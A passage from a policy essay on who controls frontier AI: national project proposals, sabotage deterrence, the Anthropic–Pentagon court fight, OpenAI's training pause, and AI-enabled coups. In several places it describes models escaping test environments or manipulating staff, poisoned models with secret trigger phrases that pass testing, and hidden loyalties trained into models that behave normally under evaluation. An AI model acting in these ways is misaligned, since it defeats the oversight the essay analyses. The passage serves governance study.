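| Verification project | Develop ways to check whether countries obey an agreement to limit AI |
| Automated research plan | Decide how far AI may speed up AI research, and use it for safety work too |

Leaders would get a report every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever training grew by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two, measured in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more processing, while Google DeepMind's used a factor of six. Reaching 10,000 times the effective compute would trigger 13 reports under OpenAI's rule and five under Google DeepMind's.

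A junior engineer who suspected that a model was trying to escape its test environment could ask a designated colleague to stop the training run immediately. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have to justify the halt to the project's risk team within an hour, and the board would hear of a credible threat within several more hours. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker stop the line.

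Before work resumed, the technical teams would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The board would also vote on safety cases before training, after its first stage, before staff used the model, and before the model got new powers such as internet access. Approval would need more than a simple majority.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for much more advanced models, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that had set up the project to beat China might find a pause hard to accept. After a merger, it would at least not have to worry that another American company would carry on in the meantime.

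These features deal much better with accidents than with abuse. An engineer can stop a training run that looks dangerous, but that doesn't prevent a leader from misusing a finished model that works as intended. The president's power to order a halt is of little use if the president is the one misusing the project. The board would be the main obstacle to such abuse, so its authority would have to come from Congress and survive pressure from the executive it is meant to check.

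### An allied partnership with inspectors

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes that several countries share control of such a project. The United States, its allies and private companies would jointly carry out frontier training runs at highly secure sites. They would start with a pilot, invest more if it worked, bring in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

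An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would check that countries regulated frontier AI properly. Countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. Inspectors might also send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip took too long to solve it, it might be running a secret training job. The inspectors would learn nothing about the work the chips were doing, so companies could keep their trade secrets.

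This is more practical than it sounds because few firms can produce chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. The clearest case is ASML, which has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Cost is a weaker argument for a joint project. Belfield expected training runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030. On the assumptions of the earlier example, one such run would take 58 million H100s for 100 days, more than three times the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Belfield thought almost no company could afford this. But companies already spend so much on chips and data centres that a few might manage it without governments.

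Belfield acknowledges that the plan also relies on compute remaining the main source of progress. Inspectors could find a huge training run, but they would struggle to find a small one that used distillation to copy a leading model. They also could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought considers it very unclear whether a single Western project would be good or bad. Its best guess is that it would be bad, because it would concentrate power.

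The strongest argument for a single project is that, without western rivals, it could slow down for safety tests. A company that spends three extra months on such tests may lose customers to a rival. However, a government could also require every company to run the same tests. Competition has some safety benefits too, since it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to earn a reputation for being careful.

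A merger might also lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment. At the end of 2025, the five leading American labs used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, pooling the chips would gain about 11 months. But this gain would come only once, and the project would need many of the chips to serve the labs' existing customers. Merging five rival companies could easily delay work by several months. China might respond by merging its own labs or by trying harder to steal the project's weights.

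Suppose each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The probability of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be much safer, and it would still be safer if its importance attracted enough extra attacks to triple that risk to 30%. But if the government helped the five companies cut their risk to 2% each, their combined risk would be about 10% without a merger. A theft from the single project might also do more harm, because the thief would get everyone's combined work.

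Inspectors could monitor one project more easily than five, but this advantage is small because Belfield expects international rules to focus on only five to ten companies anyway.

Forethought weighs these benefits against several ways a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice misconduct. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the White House, because a president can deal with one project in far more detail than with five. The government could write rules to prevent this, but it could later change them, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses money whether or not the rules change.

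A single project would also be a single point of failure. If its scientists wrongly judged a model to be safe, no other lab would have an equally good model to test it with. The project would also be a more attractive target for anyone who wanted to misuse it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* discusses the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. That would require a very large intelligence explosion, which chip shortages and slow experiments might prevent.

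The case for one project therefore depends most on whether governments are unable to regulate and protect several companies well enough, because a merger adds little if they can. The case for several depends on the companies being independent enough to check one another and the state. They may be less independent than they look, because they rent chips from some of the same owners and answer to the same president. Forethought's guess that several projects would be better seems right for a country that can still regulate its companies, since poor regulation is easier to correct later than a merger is to undo.

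Some proposals combine the two. Forethought suggests a central project limited to doing the first, most expensive stage of training and testing the result. Competing companies would then adapt the model and sell access to it. Another option is to keep several companies but make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, rivals could always buy a model about a year behind the leader's. Open-weight models are currently less than a year behind, so the rule would matter only if the leader's advantage grew.

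### The threat of sabotage

A national project could also provoke other countries to try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. Rivals would have reason to act because that state could overpower everyone else if it succeeded, or endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI.

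Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. A rival might start by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, and finally attack its data centres or their power supply, with missiles if necessary. Each side knows this, so neither should try to race ahead. The three therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they think China would notice and treat as a threat.

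Whether a rival would really attack depends on more than fear. Let p be the probability that the project will bring disaster for the rival if left alone, s the chance that sabotage prevents this, L the harm from the disaster and C the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival when

p × s × L > C.

If L is 100, C is 20 and sabotage works half the time (s = 50%), the rival should attack once p exceeds 40%. If retaliation would do twice as much harm, p has to exceed 80%. If the project keeps copies of its weights elsewhere and can move to other data centres, s might fall to 20%, and then the attack would not be worthwhile even if the disaster were certain.

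The main objections can be stated in terms of this formula. The value of p is very hard to estimate, because a spy who sees a large training run may not know what the model will be able to do. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous AI exists, so a mistaken estimate could start a war over a project that was never close to dominance. AI that speeds up its own development might also leave too little time to react. Destroying a data centre may only delay a project, since its staff and ideas survive. A rival may also doubt that its opponent would bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country, and then the threat would not deter it.

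A threat of covert sabotage is more believable than a threat of missile strikes, and fear of it could make a government hesitate. To make the situation more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres away from cities, agreeing in advance how far each kind of attack might escalate, and allowing inspections, which would give rivals a better estimate of p. However, the threat works best against one large project at a few known sites. A government that expected sabotage would have a reason to spread its chips over many sites and hide some of them, which would also make inspection harder.

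## The United States government and Anthropic: who commands a privately built model

The Genesis Mission can give researchers access to companies' models only while the government and the companies agree on how to use them. In early 2026, Anthropic and the American military stopped agreeing on how to use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses, while the government wanted to allow any lawful use. The dispute went to two federal courts, and one ruled for Anthropic and the other for the government.

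### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. These restrictions caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

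That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to obey the law would not have prevented them. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

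On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either name it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label a little over an hour later. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the formal notice later that day.

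### What the label does

Supply-chain laws are meant to keep compromised products out of government systems. A supplier might, for example, hide code in a router that lets a foreign spy agency shut it down. The Pentagon had never before labeled an American company a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect*.

The label keeps Anthropic from supplying the military's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The Pentagon's chief information officer also ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using the products in defence work.

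Hegseth's announcement went much further, forbidding any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Google sells cloud services to the Pentagon and rents chips to Anthropic, so the order, taken literally, would have made it choose between the two customers. The government later conceded in court that no law authorised this ban. Its lawyers also said the directives would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

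### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked with similar restrictions for two years and had raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

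She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. A supplier that openly insists on contract terms does neither. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never told Congress which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than the under secretary for intelligence.

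The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not do either to a model already in use, and the government did not rebut that evidence. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. Lin answered that many suppliers of defence software could do the same, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it.

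Tests offer limited protection against a poisoned model. Suppose the model fails on one ordinary request in 10,000. Someone who tries 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A fault that appears only after a secret phrase might never show up. The same risk applies to every model whose training the Pentagon cannot inspect, so replacing Claude with a rival's closed model would not remove it.

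Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. It remained free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

### The appeals ruling

The other case began in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the label while the case continued. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

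| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252, on military procurement | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| **Whose conduct counts** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
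| **Ruling** | The label is unlawful | The label is lawful |

The majority's argument depends on the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this counts as manipulating how the product works. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

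The majority cited as evidence cases in which Claude had refused government requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis, objects that Anthropic later resolved these problems. The incident the government stressed in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude. That version has stricter safeguards than Claude Gov.

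The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority excused the lack of a prior hearing because the matter was urgent, with the Iran war starting within days of the dispute.

The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply-chain risk", because the laws use different words, but they conflict on retaliation. The majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the label, since the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed. That is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not provoke the government, but it does not explain why Michael's memo listed the company's behaviour in the press as a reason.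 Both courts may be partly right, if the Pentagon wanted to end the relationship because of the refusal and did so with such force because of the publicity.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only conduct similar to sabotage and malicious acts, which come before it in the law. She warned that the majority's reading would allow the government to exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying.

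The Pentagon's complaint is still reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI model keeps control over its lawful uses. A commander cannot plan around a tool that may not carry out an order. But this is mainly a reason to buy a different model. The Pentagon replies that ordinary purchasing rules would not adequately cover Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin noted, however, that existing rules already restrict some subcontracts and that Michael's memo had not raised the subcontractor problem.

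On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this court to grant it because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Washington label stands, and contractors have to treat it as binding despite the California ruling (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Neither ruling bars civilian agencies from using Claude.

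In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The limits he described are broader than the two restrictions Anthropic had insisted on in the contract talks.

### Two models withdrawn in June

The supply-chain label governs what the military and its contractors may use, but the government can also take a model away from the public. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July.

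The order barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Americans lost access too, probably because an online service has no quick way to check every user's nationality.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the government's order was apparently triggered by a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak can be seriously dangerous if the model is good at hacking. But Transformer criticises the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous. Because the government was already fighting Anthropic in court, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing the company. They would have the same doubt about a justified order, so there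 is good reason to publish the standard before issuing one.

### Voluntary access before release

Also in June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to check whether the models have dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software.

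The administration says this is cooperation, not a licence. The order explicitly states that it creates no mandatory licensing requirement, and Just Security notes that the president could lawfully have imposed one only under an existing law or a new act of Congress.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is nonetheless licensing in practice. Two weeks after Commerce forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

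This argument is convincing about the incentive, because a company that declines to show the government its model risks losing the model after customers have started to depend on it. Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days, but the next company would have no guarantee that its own would return as quickly. It is less clear how often the government would carry out such a threat, and a court might stop it from doing so. A real licensing law would at least specify what companies had to prove and how they could appeal.

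The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, and was still refusing to release details in November, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models the framework covers. Tech Policy Press warns that if the test is the amount of compute used in training, a developer could stay just under the limit, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with extra training that takes little compute.

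Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover open models. The government therefore has the most influence over American companies that keep their weights secret, and very little over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

### What each side can do

Legal control and technical control over Claude are in different hands.

| Lever | Anthropic | The government |
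|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Trains the model and chooses whom to supply | Can technically keep running a copy already on its systems |
| **Updates** | Decides how the next model will behave | Tests each new model and can reject it |
| **Usage rules** | Can put limits in a contract, but cannot see whether the military obeys them | Can demand "all lawful uses" |
| **Contracts** | Can refuse to sell | Can stop buying, exclude the company, or threaten to compel it |
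| **Export law** | Can challenge an order in court | Can cut off foreign users, and in practice everyone |
| **Secrecy** | Can keep unreleased models and training methods private | Can keep prompts, operations and the framework private |

Once Claude is on a military system, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off, and cannot read what users ask it. This version scores how risky each request looks, but Anthropic does not see the scores, and the scoring cannot block an answer. Anthropic therefore relies on the Pentagon's promise to avoid the two forbidden uses. If the Pentagon broke that promise, Anthropic could learn of it only from a leak, a journalist or the Pentagon itself.

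Anthropic's technical control over a model comes from training it, before handing it over. If Claude has learned to refuse a task, it will still refuse on a classified network that no Anthropic employee can access. So in describing the same product, Anthropic stressed that it had no access, while the appeals court stressed that the company had already shaped what the model would do.

The Pentagon also accused Anthropic of wanting a say in operations. Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a forbidden use. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage rules. Even so, if only the supplier could grant exceptions to a rule, it would have a veto in those cases, and an urgent call in the middle of an operation is a poor way to settle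 them.

Anthropic's strongest long-term leverage is access to its next model. Claude cannot receive small updates like ordinary software, so each improvement requires a complete replacement. A government that broke with Anthropic could keep its old copy, but the copy would not improve. Given the lags described earlier, an open-weight model might match that copy within three to ten months. The government would then have little reason to keep it, and could run the open model without any company's permission.

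### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models to support its operations, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. Claude reportedly ran inside the military's Maven targeting system, from the software company Palantir.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause of that strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

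Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. His answer is consistent with the court evidence that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model, and it means the company could neither confirm nor rule out a mistake by Claude. No public evidence shows that Claude chose the school as a target or that the strike broke Anthropic's rule against autonomous warfare.

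That rule would not have helped much if a person did approve the strike. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had less than half an hour for each target, and a hundred teams less than two and a half hours. The number of reviewers is not public. If they saw only the outdated intelligence the software used, more time might not have revealed that the building was a school.

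Each party can therefore blame another. Anthropic supplied a general model, Palantir built the system around it, intelligence staff provided the data, and officers approved the strike. The military had the final authority and holds the records that could show who made which mistake, so it bears the main responsibility for explaining what happened. An investigation would need the intelligence file, the system's recommendation and the time each reviewer spent on it. Without these, the companies' denials and the officials' accusations don't prove much.

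### OpenAI's pause

In the Anthropic dispute, the government knew which product it wanted to control, but a company may also have to decide what to do about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. For example, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

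OpenAI deserves credit for stopping work that its rivals could continue. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as an emergency, when the danger was over and what to tell the public.

Few outsiders, if any, could have ordered the pause. The voluntary framework covers access shortly before release, which may come months after a model first becomes dangerous. Export controls can keep a model from foreigners, but they are poorly suited to halting an experiment inside an American company. The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI could have cut it off, if they had known about the incident and been willing to lose a very large customer. Congress could give a regulator the power to block risky training, as Amodei has proposed, but it has not.

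Checking the pause would have been difficult too. A data centre's owner might notice from electricity use that a large training run had stopped, but could not tell from that what the model had done online or whether the repairs worked. Unlike the Waymo incidents, this one happened out of public view. An inspector at OpenAI would have needed access to the training logs and the right to keep the run stopped until someone independent had read them.

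## The argument that AI could let a small group seize power, and the proposed checks

Courts, contracts and inspectors work best on people who broadly accept limits on their power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about people who do not. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for Forethought, they argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

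1. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and experts.
2. AI may become able to replace those people.
3. A few people may control that AI.
4. Those few could then take and keep power even if almost everyone else refused to help.

The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow supports the first premise. Communist hardliners tried to seize power, but commanders would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

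A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be stopped by a refusal or a warning. Suppose it needs 20 people in key posts, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. If AI fills 17 of the posts, only three people have to agree, and the chance rises to 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%. In reality, people's decisions depend on what they expect others to do. A soldier who expects a coup to succeed has a reason to join it, just as a depositor who expects a bank run has a reason to withdraw money. One public refusal can stop a plot by changing those expectations, but it can also come too late.

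The second premise is a forecast. AI already does much expert and office work, but robots struggle with tasks as simple as screwing in a light bulb, so they cannot replace an army. The third premise fits the concentration of chips and leading models, but open-weight models weaken it because they follow the leading models within months.

The argument also assumes that the AI will obey. Copies of one model tend to decide alike, so if its developer has trained it to refuse to help with a coup, thousands of copies may refuse at once. Refusal would then still be a check, but it would depend on whoever trains the model. The appeals court in Washington has made such training harder for suppliers to the American government by counting trained refusals as a way of manipulating a product. Plotters would also run the risk that their AI turned out to have other goals, when they had few human helpers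 left to restrain it.

### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could let a small group seize power. In the first, a head of government or a general openly replaces staff with AI that is loyal to one leader. Each replacement may look like ordinary modernisation. The AI might follow any order from that leader, including unlawful orders that a human officer could refuse.

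The second is a hidden loyalty, in which people inside an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly while it behaves normally in tests. A government that then used the model in its army or ministries would be relying on a system that serves someone else. If AI does much of the work of building its successors, it might also pass the loyalty on to them.

The third route is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government could have a model far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. It would not need any special loyalty to them, because it would follow their instructions while everyone else had weaker tools. This route depends most on the length of the lead, including the months when a developer has a model it has not yet released. A single national project would make this route easier, since no other domestic developer would have a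 comparable model.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose influence over their governments without anyone plotting to seize power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) start from rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or minerals. These states rely little on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to educate them or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect if its profits replace wages as the main source of tax revenue.

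Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's lifetime taxes by $30,000. Even a government that cares only about money will pay for the school. If AI pushes wages down until the extra tax is only $2,000, the same government saves $8,000 per pupil by closing it.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

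Norway, a generous democracy, is also a reason to doubt that the curse is inevitable. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 a person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, argue that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their own survival. If so, a ruler whom AI protects from revolt has one less reason to be generous.

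*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond taxes. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. States also need them as soldiers and officials. The paper argues that these needs keep institutions roughly in line with what people want, even in countries without free elections.

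As AI takes over these roles, institutions may drift away from human interests. A company that automates its work may grow richer, lobby for laws that favour automation, and then automate more. Competitors that keep people in charge lose business, and states that keep people in charge fear falling behind rivals. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI obey its owner would not solve this, because competition puts pressure on the owners too.

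More competition between AI companies might not be enough either. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) distinguishes two dangers. The first is AI companies' power over the rest of the economy, which competition policy could reduce because that power depends on how hard it is to catch up with them. The second is that elites might stop needing workers, which could happen however many AI companies there were. A hundred competing suppliers would probably make AI labour cheaper, which would weaken workers' bargaining position further.

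*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that these accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. But chip factories and electricity grids depend on functioning states and paying customers, so a society in serious decline might stop producing better AI.

A gradual loss of control needs different remedies from a coup because it may involve no conspirator whom an audit could expose. Citizens would also have no particular day on which they could see that they had lost control.

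### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

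For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Someone who gave the levels 5, 10, 30, 40 and 15 points would have an average severity of

0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.5.

They did this for two versions of the next five years, one with no new measures against AI risks and one with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Finally, everyone picked three main concerns from the whole list. These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

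| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth by estimated chance of catastrophe, but the top few risks differ so little that their order is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. With pragmatic measures, the estimate fell to 11%. It ranked second among the experts' main concerns, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

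The study is good evidence that many specialists take concentrated power seriously and do not expect modest measures to remove the danger. It does not show that a coup has an 18% chance, because the category also covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One expert may have imagined a dictator and another a few very rich companies. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or worldwide authoritarian rule. These outcomes differ greatly in severity, since $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

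The panel may also have been unusually worried. Its members work on AI risk, some volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. There have been no AI coups to check the estimates against, and the panel members may have agreed after three rounds partly because they had all read the same arguments.

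The experts' answers about responsibility may be more useful than their probability estimates. For nearly all risks, they gave the most responsibility to developers of general AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered ordinary users extremely vulnerable to power centralisation, and those expected to prevent it include the people best placed to gain from it.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

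Several American companies have models of similar strength, so plotters with one model might face defenders with another. While that remains true, it is a strong objection to the exclusive-access route. The objection is weaker if a leader already commands an automated army, because rival companies have no troops. Other countries might oppose the coup, or they might welcome a friendlier ruler. Fear of rival states also gives governments a reason to automate their armed forces sooner.

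Slow adoption would leave more time to respond. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly without becoming powers of their own. Organisations have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and overcome resistance before they can use AI well. However, a coup would require AI adoption only in some key posts, not across the whole economy. Some military work has already changed quickly, as Maven's thousand targets in a day showed.

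Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since set out a fuller position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly society changes. For example, AI may find drugs much faster, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and do not simply want to preserve such delays.

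Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and long, open-ended work. When AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected their papers. Governing a country against its people's will is also very open-ended, with no quick test of whether a decision was right. That is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon replace a whole state, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do particular jobs, such as surveillance. Newer models may also do better, so Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly.

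They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make exclusive access harder to keep. They therefore want more *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. Resilience to a coup might mean communications that no single office can shut down and local officials who can work without the central system.

Courts and elections also still work in the countries that lead in AI, apart from China. A federal judge ruled against the Trump administration in the Anthropic case, and American voters can replace their president. But judges rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI did the officials' work, a ruling would take effect only if the AI followed it.

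For the slow path, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing decisions to AI is not a permanent loss of control if people keep real decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions able to change the arrangement. A ministry would probably pass this test if it could run for a month without its AI, but would fail if it had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work.

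### If everyone has powerful AI

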